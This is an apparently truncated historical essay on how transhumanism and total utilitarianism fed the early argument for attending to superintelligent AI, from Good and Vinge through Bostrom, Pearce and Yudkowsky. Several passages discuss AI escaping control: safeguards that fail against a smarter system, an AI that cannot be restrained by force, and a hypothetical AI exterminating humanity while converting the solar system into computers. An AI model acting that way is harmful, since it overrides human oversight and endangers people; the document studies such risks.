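# Transhumanism and utilitarianism in the early case for attending to transformative AI

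## Transhumanism, utilitarianism and the question about AI

Transhumanism is the view that it is good to use technology to overcome human biological limits, such as ageing, and to explore ways of living beyond them. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of well-being, including that of people who would exist only because of the act. Around 2000, a small group of writers, many of whom drew on both ideas, argued that machines far cleverer than any human deserved urgent moral attention. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) reject much of the outlook behind this argument, but describe that outlook as the original and by far the most influential in the academic study of human extinction.

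### What transhumanists want

Most political thinking takes human nature as given. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that transhumanists give up the assumption that the "human condition" is at root a constant. Bostrom (2003) formally defined transhumanism in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which the World Transhumanist Association published. Under this definition, transhumanism is first a movement which holds that fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason is possible and desirable, especially with technologies that would end ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. It is also the study of the potential benefits and dangers of such technologies. Bostrom called the effort to understand the dangers and prevent disasters an essential part of the transhumanist agenda.

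A doctor who cures a seventy-year-old of cancer, for example, extends a life that ageing will still end fairly soon. A transhumanist wants to stop the ageing. Bostrom thought that anyone who stayed as healthy as a thirty-year-old for five centuries, and kept gathering memories and skills, would probably become a *posthuman* through that alone. A posthuman is a being whose basic capacities exceed ours by so much that it is no longer unambiguously human. He thought a posthuman could also be an "upload", which is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, or an artificial intelligence with no human past. AI therefore has two roles in transhumanist thought, because it might give humans longer and better lives and might also be posthuman itself.

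### Total utilitarianism and the happy child

Utilitarians agree that we should maximize total well-being when the same people will exist whatever we do, but they disagree about acts that change who exists. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) defines the total view as the claim that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. The value of an outcome with *N* people at an average well-being of *Q* is *N* × *Q*, where zero well-being is the level at which a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 are equally good, since both contain 1,000 units. Adding another 100 people at level 5 to the second world makes it better than the first, although nobody who was already there has gained anything. Total utilitarianism adds that we should bring about the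 best outcome we can by this ranking.

Suppose a couple could have a happy child, with a life worth 80 units, and everyone else would be exactly as well off as before. On the total view, having the child makes the world better by 80 units because the happy life is good in itself, apart from any joy it brings the parents. Chappell and colleagues note the starker implication that creating a new person at level 100 does more good than raising an existing person from level 1 to level 100.

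On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so the world loses nothing if the couple stay childless. The best-known early argument for this is in Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). He held that a utilitarian duty always arises on somebody's account, so a duty to have the child would require that the birth make somebody happier. It would not make the parents or the neighbours happier, because the example stipulates that it wouldn't. Nor would it make the child happier, since "happier" compares two states and the child was in no state before. The couple may therefore choose either way.

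Narveson also addressed the reply that adding a happier person would raise average happiness. If *N* people have an average happiness of 1 and the newcomer has 2, the average rises to (*N* + 2)/(*N* + 1). He compared this to the king of an imaginary country, Fervia, telling his people that their happiness will soon increase because a city of blissful Martians is joining the realm. The average rises only because the Martians now count as Fervians, and none of the existing Fervians gains anything.

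J. J. C. Smart, one of the few thoroughgoing utilitarians of the time, had the opposite intuition. He preferred a universe of two million happy beings to a universe of one million who were just as happy, though he admitted that he would not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. Narveson answered that there is nothing to argue about, because the size of population one likes is a matter of taste. Much later, he summarized his thesis as the claim that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy but not to making happy people.

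He thought he was saying what utilitarianism really implies, yet people often speak of "the utilitarian case" for attending to AI as if there were only one. Parfit described this as a disagreement about the form of the utilitarian principle, which can be impersonal ("We ought to increase happiness") or person-affecting ("It is better to do what affects people for the better"). The couple's child is a gain only under the impersonal form.

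Both forms have difficulties. Derek Parfit showed that the total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, there is some much larger population that would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living (wording reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, 2006). Person-affecting views have difficulty accounting for misery. Narveson accepted that a couple ought not to have a child who would suffer all its life, so on his account a possible child's unhappiness is a reason against creating it, but its happiness is no reason in favour. Chappell and colleagues object that the simplest view of this kind ranks an empty world above a world of people with excellent lives and a few with a terrible disease. That result seems too strong for most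 people to accept, though more complicated versions of the view avoid it.

### Why neither idea implies the other

A transhumanist need not want to maximize total welfare or any other sum. Bostrom wrote that transhumanism is "compatible with a variety of ethical systems", and the common core he described is about individuals. In his account, the human condition improves when people get more opportunity to shape themselves and their lives according to their informed wishes, and those who would rather stay as they are should be free to do so.

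This common core conflicts with the total view on one point, the replacement of existing people. According to Bostrom, transhumanists hold that people are not disposable, and that it would be wrong to let existing people die unnecessarily in order to replace them with new and "better" ones. A total utilitarian can oppose most replacements on practical grounds, such as the fear and grief they would cause. But the total view would favour a replacement if the newcomers' well-being exceeded everything lost.

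The variety of views within the movement supports the same conclusion. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More repeats his 1990 definition, under which transhumanists seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form, guided by "life-promoting principles and values". More co-founded the Extropy Institute, and the seven principles he wrote for its followers include self-transformation, self-direction and an open society, but not maximum welfare. James Hughes's democratic transhumanism adds equality and solidarity. David Pearce comes closest to utilitarianism, since he wants biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world, but one can share that aim without thinking that more happy beings would make the world better.

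Utilitarianism does not entail transhumanism either, since nothing in *N* × *Q* refers to technology. A utilitarian may conclude that preventing malaria or getting hens out of cages produces the most well-being per pound, and spend a career on either without forming an opinion about posthumans. A utilitarian who doubts that computers can feel anything would assign no value to a civilisation of uploads, however large. Another might care a great deal about the next million years and hope only that they contain ordinary people living ordinary good lives.

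The two ideas do share an indifference to species. Bostrom reported that transhumanists reject any strong tie between moral status and membership of *Homo sapiens*, and utilitarians count well-being equally, whoever has it. This makes the ideas easy to combine. Someone who accepts both can count a digital mind's happiness at full value and regard a very large number of such minds as a very large good.

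### Catastrophe, extinction and existential risk

Three terms for disaster sound alike, and later disputes turn on the differences between them.

A *global catastrophe* kills or gravely harms a large part of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed a quarter of the world's people would be one, even if the survivors rebuilt their cities a century later.

*Human extinction* is the death of every human being, for instance after the impact of a sufficiently large asteroid.

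An *existential risk* is a wider notion. Bostrom originally defined it, in wording that Cremer and Kemp quote, as a risk where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers cases in which nobody dies early. Cremer and Kemp's example is a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for the next billion years but makes no major technological progress. Such a future never reaches technological maturity, Bostrom's term for the stage at which a civilisation has nearly the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. In his later typology, failure to reach that stage is one kind of existential catastrophe.

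Cremer and Kemp complain that this classification treats a billion peaceful years and a nuclear extinction as morally equivalent. That overstates the problem a little, because two outcomes can fall in one class without being equally bad. But they are right that the classification rests on a value judgement. Whether the billion years are a disaster depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is, and someone with no transhumanist hopes might call them a triumph.

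By Bostrom's definition, humans could also go extinct without an existential catastrophe. If they gradually gave way to posthuman successors who flourished for aeons, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but intelligent life that began on Earth would still be realising its potential.

### The argument about AI

"Transformative AI" is a later term for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects. Writers around 2000 usually spoke of *superintelligence*, or sometimes "ultraintelligence", which they defined by ability. The FAQ describes it as an intellect far better than the cleverest people at almost everything, from making scientific discoveries to judging wisely and dealing with others. These writers also spoke of the *singularity*, a hypothetical point at which progress becomes so fast that the world changes almost beyond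 recognition within months or even hours. The mechanism they had in mind was a feedback loop in which a system smarter than its designers designs a still smarter one, more quickly than they could have done, and the process repeats. The older and newer terms are not interchangeable, because an AI might transform the economy without being superintelligent in this sense.

Bostrom reported that many transhumanists expected superintelligence before 2050, partly because of an estimate of the hardware required. The estimate assumed that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 synapses and firing 100 times a second. At roughly ten computer instructions per signal, that comes to 10<sup>17</sup> instructions per second. Other methods gave figures as low as 10<sup>14</sup>, which IBM's largest machine was due to pass in 2005. Bostrom conceded that it was harder to say how long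 the software would take. He thought superintelligence might be the last invention humans would need to make, since it could take over further research itself. He thought the most important question was how to make its arrival more likely to benefit us.

With these pieces in place, the joint argument runs as follows:

1. Posthuman futures could be very good, containing lives far better than any that people live now.
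2. More good lives are better than fewer, whoever lives them and whenever they occur.
3. Advanced AI could open the way to such a future, or close it for good.
4. Therefore AI deserves priority among the things that people now alive could work on.

Premise 1 comes from transhumanism and premise 2 from total utilitarianism. Premise 3 is a forecast, which neither idea supports by itself. The argument also assumes, though its proponents did not always say so, that work done now can change how AI turns out. If nobody could influence a disaster, nobody would have a reason to work on it, however terrible it was.

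The argument from the premises to "priority" usually relies on *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> intelligent beings who could yet exist if humanity never leaves the Earth. Suppose that some work on AI raised the chance of that future by one in a million. Its expected value would be ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. A reader who accepts the arithmetic and the one-in-a-million figure will find it hard to name a cause with a higher expected value, although a person-affecting view would exclude most of those ten billion lives from the calculation.

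Two critics, Cremer and Kemp, restate the argument as the "techno-utopian approach", which adds strong longtermism to transhumanism and utilitarianism as a third foundation. Strong longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is the most important moral priority. It may not need to be a separate foundation, because if well-being counts equally whenever it occurs, and most of the well-being we can affect lies far in the future, then something close to strong longtermism already follows.

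Whether this argument needs both transhumanism and utilitarianism is an open question. Someone who only wants to survive, and wants everyone they know to survive, has a reason to worry about dangerous machines even if they have no view on posthumans or the value of extra people. It is not obvious how much the two ideas add to that reason.

The other is what the argument recommends, since giving AI priority could mean building it sooner, building it more carefully, or something else. The FAQ supports more than one answer. Bostrom wrote there that about 150,000 people die every day, so each week's delay in life extension means a million deaths, and that at least some fields of technology should move at maximal speed. He also wrote that before anyone runs a superintelligence, its builders should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternatives. If a superintelligence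 turned out to be the quickest route to life extension, then by his estimate each week spent making that case would mean another million deaths.

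## How the two ideas came together

### Machines that design machines

The argument about AI is older than the alliance of transhumanism and utilitarianism, and I. J. Good, whom later writers usually credit with it, relied on neither. Good was a British statistician who had served in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most people date to 1965, began with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. He used the term "intelligence explosion" for the feedback loop that would follow, and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

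*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) ends its quotation there, but Good's sentence continues. A longer extract on the reading site Bookmate includes his proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Good had already raised the concern behind the proviso in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

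Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the route in more detail. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also answered the objection that nobody can properly motivate a machine that feels neither pleasure nor pain. Homing missiles, he replied, already behave as if they had motives, and machines might turn out to have feelings. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come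 into conflict.

Good wanted faster science, especially medicine, and sensible political advice. He did not add up well-being, and he had little interest in posthumans. He came closest when he remarked that, if machine intelligence turned out to have a limit, the main hope for explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women, whom he valued for what they might discover. A total utilitarian might also have welcomed the extra people in a world without disease, provided their lives were good, but Good listed overpopulation among the problems the machines would create and have to help solve.

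The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea and called it the singularity, a word the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used in 1958 when recalling a conversation with John von Neumann. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence would soon bring a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He expected the means to create them to exist within thirty years, by 2023, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. He asked whether people could avoid such progress and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive, questions that don't require a theory of value.

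The roboticist Hans Moravec belongs to the same line. Bostrom lists him with Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and himself among the people who gave reasons for taking seriously the possibility of human-level AI in the first half of this century. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023), a hostile history of how transhumanism entered the mainstream, cites Moravec in connection with a more exotic hope, that a superintelligence will solve our problems, merge with us and spread through the galaxy. This hope is transhumanist, but it becomes a utilitarian argument only with the added claim that a galaxy full of happy minds is better than an empty one.

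### The Extropians

The Extropians, the first organised transhumanists in the modern sense, did not combine transhumanism with utilitarianism. Max More and Tom Morrow, who coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute ran conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list may have mattered more, since many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. Regulars on the list included Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, who both later wrote a good deal about the future of AI.

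More had changed his surname from O'Connor, and he said the new name captured his goal, "always to improve, never to be static". His original principles, in the same spirit, were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, meaning order that arises from people's free choices without a central plan. Gleiberman describes the early Extropians as decidedly libertarian, often hostile to the idea of government, and eager to speed up new technologies. More later moved away from libertarianism and replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", a principle that opposes authoritarian control and favours decentralised power.

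This ideal and the total view can give opposite advice. A man who has tripled his own lifespan and memory and keeps all his money for further improvements has lived up to the five principles rather well. A total utilitarian would ask how much good the money could have done elsewhere, and might favour taxing him to pay for it. An early Extropian would see that tax as the kind of central control that "spontaneous order" was meant to exclude. "Boundless expansion" also doesn't require anyone to create happy people, since it only removes limits on what individuals may become and leaves them to decide how far to go.

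### Pearce, Bostrom and their association

The British philosopher David Pearce explicitly joined the two ideas. In his online manifesto, *The hedonistic imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would eventually rid the living world of pain and every other unpleasant experience. He proposed a three-stage biological programme. People would first boost the brain's dopamine system, which handles reward, by increasing the number of dopamine-producing neurons and weakening the feedback that restrains them. They would then enhance the function of serotonin, a neurotransmitter associated with calm and well-being. Finally, gene therapy would permanently remove the genetic basis of suffering. In *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce (2009) still stood by the manifesto's prediction that the world's last unpleasant experience would be a precisely dateable event within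 roughly the next thousand years.

According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, Pearce called the project of ending suffering by changing biology "technically feasible" and, on utilitarian grounds, "ethically mandatory". He combined the utilitarian view that suffering is bad in any creature that can suffer with a transhumanist willingness to redesign the creature. A utilitarian who took human and animal biology as fixed could only try to improve the conditions in which people and animals live.

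Pearce also had a positive programme, which he called "paradise engineering". Bostrom explains that in Pearce's utopia people would be motivated by "gradients of bliss" instead of pleasure and pain. Someone who touched a hot stove would presumably feel somewhat less blissful, and that drop would be enough to make them pull their hand away.

Pearce's programme relies on drugs, genes and nanotechnology and gives superintelligence no special part, so it was not yet the argument about AI. There is also some doubt about which form of utilitarianism he held. Bostrom attributes to him a "hedonistic utilitarianism", which in its usual form counts pleasure in favour of an outcome and pain against it. Ludwig Raal, who interviewed Pearce much later, contrasts his own classical leanings with Pearce's "negative utilitarianism", the view that reducing suffering takes priority over adding happiness. If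 Raal is right, Pearce's ethics strongly supports abolishing existing misery but gives very little support to filling the galaxy with happy people. The premise that more good lives are better than fewer would then have to come from someone else.

In early 1998 Pearce and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that academics could respect, free of the "cultishness" critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. Bostrom wrote the association's FAQ, but more than fifty people commented on the drafts, and he credits major parts and ideas to several others, including Pearce, More, Kathryn Aegis (a feminist and disability rights activist) and Sandberg (then a neuroscience student). The association brought utilitarians and libertarians into one movement without requiring either group to adopt the other's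 ethics.

Gleiberman gives a less flattering account of the same events. She argues that by the late 1990s, the link with radical libertarianism and unrestrained optimism had become a liability for those who wanted people to take transhumanism seriously. Her best evidence is a 2002 strategy document by James Hughes, the sociologist who became the association's secretary. Hughes urged transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments must act to make the new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. This shows that at least one leader thought about how the movement looked, but he may also have believed what he recommended, since his democratic transhumanism gave him principled reasons for it.

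The wish for respectability may also have influenced Bostrom's account of the movement's origins. He traces transhumanism to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment. The forerunners he names include Francis Bacon, who wanted to use science to master nature and improve human life, and the Marquis de Condorcet, who speculated that medicine might lengthen life without any fixed limit. He credits the biologist Julian Huxley with what appears to be the first use of the word "transhumanism", in 1957. Bostrom plays down the connection to Friedrich Nietzsche, whom many readers would expect to find on the list because he taught that man is something to be overcome. He says Nietzsche was thinking of personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals, not of technology. In his view, transhumanism "probably has as much or more in common" with Nietzsche's English contemporary John Stuart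 Mill, because of its Enlightenment roots, its emphasis on individual liberty and its concern for the welfare of all humans and other sentient beings.

Mill is a convenient ancestor for such a mixed movement because he was both a liberal and a utilitarian. More's followers could claim him for his defense of liberty, and Pearce's for his theory of happiness. But Bostrom points only to a resemblance and does not show that any transhumanist took the idea from Mill. Elise Bohan sides with Bostrom on Nietzsche, finding little more than "surface-level similarities" between Nietzsche's thought and transhumanism. She also reports that More insists on the connection, though even those who affirm it concede that it is fairly weak.

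Bostrom was cautious about AI itself. He reported that transhumanists disagreed about whether a singularity was likely, and he held that transhumanism did not depend on one, since better drugs, genetic engineering and anti-ageing medicine could transform human life anyway. He added that even a small probability of superintelligence soon would deserve serious attention because its impact would be so extreme. He had already made a fuller argument of this kind in a 2002 paper that defined existential risk and in *Astronomical Waste*, which estimated how many lives would go unlived if the future were lost or delayed. These papers combined transhumanism and total utilitarianism in thinking about AI far more than Pearce's manifesto did.

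### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky was about seventeen when he began writing about the Singularity for the Extropians. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that human history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. He thought that Vinge was right, and then he thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

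Within months Yudkowsky had published an essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*. He recommended it to "all humans on the planet Earth" in *Sites*, a post to the Extropians' list (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay was meant to show how incomprehensible any being smarter than a human would be, and why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. It also contained an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

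If nobody can say what smarter beings would do, nobody can say that they would treat us well, so the advice to hurry needs some further belief, for instance that greater intelligence brings better aims, or that something other than human welfare is at stake. The advice doesn't follow from utilitarianism alone, since a utilitarian who found the outcome wholly unpredictable couldn't estimate how much happiness it would bring.

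Yudkowsky kept this goal until the end of the decade. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies, resources and actions needed to reach the Singularity, and proposed an institution to pursue it. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000, and Yudkowsky soon added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete.

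The following spring the Singularity Institute announced a draft of a very different work to the Extropians' list. Yudkowsky mentioned eight months in connection with the draft, so he seems to have begun it within weeks of the institute's founding. In the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asks whether creating a mind at or above the human level will benefit the world. He wrote that success could have arbitrarily large good consequences and failure arbitrarily large bad ones. He still wanted the Singularity, but judging from the contrast with 1996, he seems to have come to doubt that it would be good regardless of the AI's goals.

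He defined Friendly AI as producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. Since such systems might quickly improve far beyond us, he ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Such safeguards might work for a while but would fail utterly in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force, so safety had to depend on the AI's goals. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, the book is about how to design a friendly goal system and much less about which goals to put in it.

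Programmers cannot list the right action for every situation, so the AI has to work it out. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where politicians fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters say that driving on the right causes fewer accidents, and the Sinisters say that driving on the left does. Both sides want to save lives, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which is correct and direct the cars accordingly. Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if the programmers were wrong about Friendliness itself. He answered that a truly perfect Friendly AI would still do the Friendly thing. If someone later wrote a book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better underlying philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match. He still had some of his teenage trust in smarter minds, but by 2001 he thought that an AI had to be built to deserve it.

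Yudkowsky also discussed an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture in mathematics, and exterminates humanity in the process. A year later Bostrom described a machine that does much the same to solve a mathematical problem. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a short history of research on existential risk, describes Bostrom as echoing Yudkowsky's ideas. Yudkowsky, though, presented the scenario as a sceptic's objection and was fairly relaxed about it. He replied that everyone in the sceptic's audience can see that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might see it too.

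There is some basis for calling this utilitarianism. Yudkowsky judged AI by its consequences, which he thought grew the further one looked into the future. In a 2002 appeal quoted by Gleiberman, his institute told potential donors that the Singularity was the most effective known way to bring "the largest possible amount of real good to the greatest number of people". A utilitarian of almost any kind could have written that, but so could someone with a person-affecting view, because the institute's examples included cancer, AIDS and world hunger, which are problems for people who already exist.

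Classical utilitarians, however, hold that only happiness is good in itself. Yudkowsky's summary of Friendliness included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". A classical utilitarian would drop the word "involuntary", since a pain somebody has chosen hurts as much as one they haven't. They also wouldn't list coercion and stupidity separately, because they would count these as bad only when they left people less happy. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, one of the anxieties Yudkowsky tries to dispel is that "blissing out" one's pleasure centre might be the highest form of existence.

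A classical total utilitarian would have to approve of an AI that rewired everybody's brain, without asking, for permanent and mindless contentment, if this produced more happiness than any alternative. By his own summary, Yudkowsky wanted AI to end coercion and stupidity, and this AI would impose both on everybody. Some utilitarians could agree with him, because they count the satisfaction of people's preferences rather than their pleasure, so calling him a utilitarian isn't absurd. "Consequentialist" is safer, because it covers anyone who judges acts by how good their outcomes are and leaves open what makes an outcome good. Yudkowsky soon revised his own answer to that question. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) based a Friendly AI's aims on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, without assuming that they would want happiness above everything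 else.

### New words for an old programme?

Yudkowsky later gave up the word "Singularity" as well. On his website he explains that it had a much narrower meaning when the institute began and has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He tells readers to forget it and returns to Good's term, "intelligence explosion". The institute's stated purpose changed too. The young Yudkowsky had wanted to bring about an intelligence explosion as fast as possible, but in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, he, Salamon and colleagues write that the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from one.

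Historians of the field disagree about what changed besides the words. Beard and Torres divide existential risk studies into three "waves". They date the first from Bostrom's 2002 paper and say it rested on transhumanism and total utilitarianism. The second grew after 2009 with effective altruism and its longtermist wing. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Beard and Torres say this wave had "no a-priori commitment" to transhumanism, though most of its members leaned towards utilitarianism. Researchers in the third, more recent wave do not commit to a single ethical theory. They study how disasters emerge from complex systems, whereas earlier writers took one cause at a time. Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not social groups, that none has replaced another, and that many scholars have moved between them without strongly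 changing their views.

Beard and Torres's description of the first wave fits Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 much better than it fits the people around him. More was not a utilitarian, Pearce's kind of utilitarianism may not have supported the argument about future lives, and Yudkowsky did not think that happiness was all that mattered. Beard and Torres class Yudkowsky with Kurzweil as a "conspicuously optimistic" believer in the Singularity, which is fair for 1996 but misleading for 2001. They also date his institute to 2005, five years too late by his own account. This matters a little because it places the institute, and with it *Creating Friendly AI*, after the Bostrom papers that they treat as the start of the field.

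The second wave did bring substantive changes. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two Oxford researchers, proposed to define an existential risk as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. Beard and Torres explain that the two were unhappy with Bostrom's definition because it excludes losses of value that don't permanently curtail humanity's potential. Suppose a totalitarian state oppresses the whole world for a long time and then collapses, so that humanity resumes its progress. A great deal of value may have been lost, but Bostrom's definition would not count that loss, while the new one does. The new definition also leaves open what is valuable, so someone with no interest in posthumans can use it.

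Gleiberman thinks changes of this kind are superficial. In her view "the outer justification has changed", while the core agenda of superintelligent AI, human enhancement, digital minds and the settlement of space "remains strikingly the same". She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". On her account, transhumanists first presented their technologies as a way to save lives. When this left them open to the charge of blind optimism, they turned to the technologies' dangers, which made them look responsible while they kept promoting the technologies.

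The dates count against this sequence. Good wrote about extermination in 1959 and Vinge about survival in 1993, when neither had a transhumanist association to protect. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, before Hughes wrote his strategy document and before the institute's appeal about cancer and hunger, which should have come first under Gleiberman's scheme. She describes Friendly AI as a quest for a positive singularity that AI safety later replaced, but in 2001 "Friendly AI" already meant preventing a powerful AI from harming people. Beard and Torres suggest more simply that people who spent the late 1990s thinking hard about what these technologies could do gradually noticed that they could also do harm. Moving from "as fast as possible" to "only with the right goals" is also a fairly large change in the agenda.

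She is right that some of the vocabulary changed for the sake of appearances. Yudkowsky more or less admits this in his remark about connotations, although he also says that his kind of Singularity has little to do with Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power. But to establish her Trojan horse claim, she would need to show what the founders of effective altruism intended. She points out that its key thinkers all had direct or peripheral links to transhumanism, but the peripheral links are weak evidence that anyone had such a plan.

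Her case is stronger on what the later writers count as a loss. She quotes Nate Soares, then director of the institute Yudkowsky had founded, who wrote in 2018 that if humanity never built artificial general intelligence and never realised its potential, it would be "a tragedy comparable (on an astronomical scale) to AGI wiping us out". Anyone who wants to live can fear extinction, but to see the other outcome as a comparable tragedy, one has to think that ordinary human life, however long and pleasant, falls very far short of what could have been.

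## What transhumanism contributes to the argument

Soares could compare a future without artificial general intelligence to extinction only because he thought humanity would miss something enormous without it. Transhumanists had given a reason to think so. That reason also influenced which outcomes they counted as existential catastrophes and their decision to single out AI among the new technologies.

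### Ways of living that nobody has tried

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) suggested that we may be as unable to understand posthuman life as a chimpanzee is to understand human life. A chimpanzee has no grasp of our ambitions or philosophies, so it cannot want them. The thoughts, feelings and activities open to a human organism are presumably a tiny part of what is physically possible, and Bostrom did not think it far-fetched that some of the rest would be extremely valuable.

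Bostrom's case for a longer life is more concrete. Seventy or eighty years is often too short for a gardener or a city planner to finish even one major project. If Beethoven and Goethe had stayed young and healthy until today, they might have become "rigid old grumps" who talked only about their early successes, but they might also have reached a maturity we can barely imagine. Bostrom concluded that because we cannot rule this out, we have a reason to develop the means of living that long and finding out.

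Bostrom argued that a way of life can be valuable to us even if nobody can now imagine or want it. He drew on a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis, on which your values are exactly the things you would want to want if you knew them perfectly and thought about them as clearly as you could. A teenager who has only heard advertising jingles may not want to hear a string quartet or to acquire the taste. If she would want the taste once she knew quartets well, they are already a value for her. In the same way, some kinds of posthuman life may be values for people now alive. Bostrom could therefore say that exploring them does not mean giving up our present values or favouring posthumans over humans.

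Lewis's theory explains how unimaginable goods could matter to us, but it isn't evidence that any exist. The chimpanzee comparison supports expecting bad surprises as well as good ones, since humans can dread their deaths decades in advance or spend half a lifetime ashamed of something, and chimpanzees presumably can't.

If an unfamiliar way of living is equally likely to be 100 units better or 100 units worse than ours, adopting it permanently has an expected gain of zero. But if a volunteer can try it first, and would lose only 5 units by coming back from a bad outcome, the expected gain is half of 100 minus half of 5, which is 47.5. Bostrom recommended something like this when he called for a "careful, incremental exploration". His argument is much weaker where nobody can turn back, as might be the case after the launch of a superintelligence.

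It is also unclear whose judgement counts on Lewis's theory. Nobody can be perfectly acquainted with posthuman life while keeping a human brain, so the person whose wishes matter would already have to be something like a posthuman. If a chimpanzee acquired a human mind and then preferred opera to fruit, it is not obvious that opera had been a value for the chimpanzee all along.

Bostrom's remarks on personal identity partly answer this. An education can transform someone's intellectual life without ending the person, and he thought that adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them, as long as most of the old memories, activities and feelings survive. This applies to moderate enhancement in steps. For changes too great for anybody to survive as the same person, he offered another reason, which is that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more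 worthwhile. This reason rests on an impersonal comparison between possible populations, of the kind a total utilitarian makes, rather than on what is good for us.

Nobody knows the numbers that determine how much all this adds to the value of the future. If there were a one-in-ten chance that posthuman lives would be a hundred times as good as ours, and they would otherwise be equally good, the expected value of a posthuman life would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9 times that of a human one. Nearly all of this comes from the figure of a hundred, and we can't use the chimpanzee comparison to choose between a hundred and two.

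Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, holds that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that it is better than being human, and he finds Bostrom's case for this badly deficient. *Transhumanist Values* makes a weaker claim, that better posthuman ways of living may exist. That possibility is enough to justify looking for them, but saying how bad it would be never to find them requires the stronger claim that being posthuman is better.

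### What counts as an existential catastrophe

For Bostrom, the core transhumanist value was the opportunity to explore posthuman life. He called global security the most fundamental condition for this, and "nonnegotiable", because nobody will explore anything if we go extinct or permanently lose the ability to develop.

In *Existential Risks*, published a year earlier, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. For an individual, "terminal" includes permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as well as death. Bostrom's definition of existential risk extends this idea to humanity as a whole, so it includes events that "drastically curtail" our potential as well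 as extinction.

In 2013 he reworded the definition. The new version, which Cremer and Kemp quote, refers to "premature extinction" and describes the potential that a catastrophe might destroy as a "potential for desirable future development". He also replaced his four classes of catastrophe from 2002 with four that roughly correspond to them. The examples below come from the 2002 paper.

| Class in 2013 | Nearest class in 2002 | Example |
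|---|---|---|
| Extinction before technological maturity | Bang | Someone releases self-replicating nanobots that eat the biosphere |
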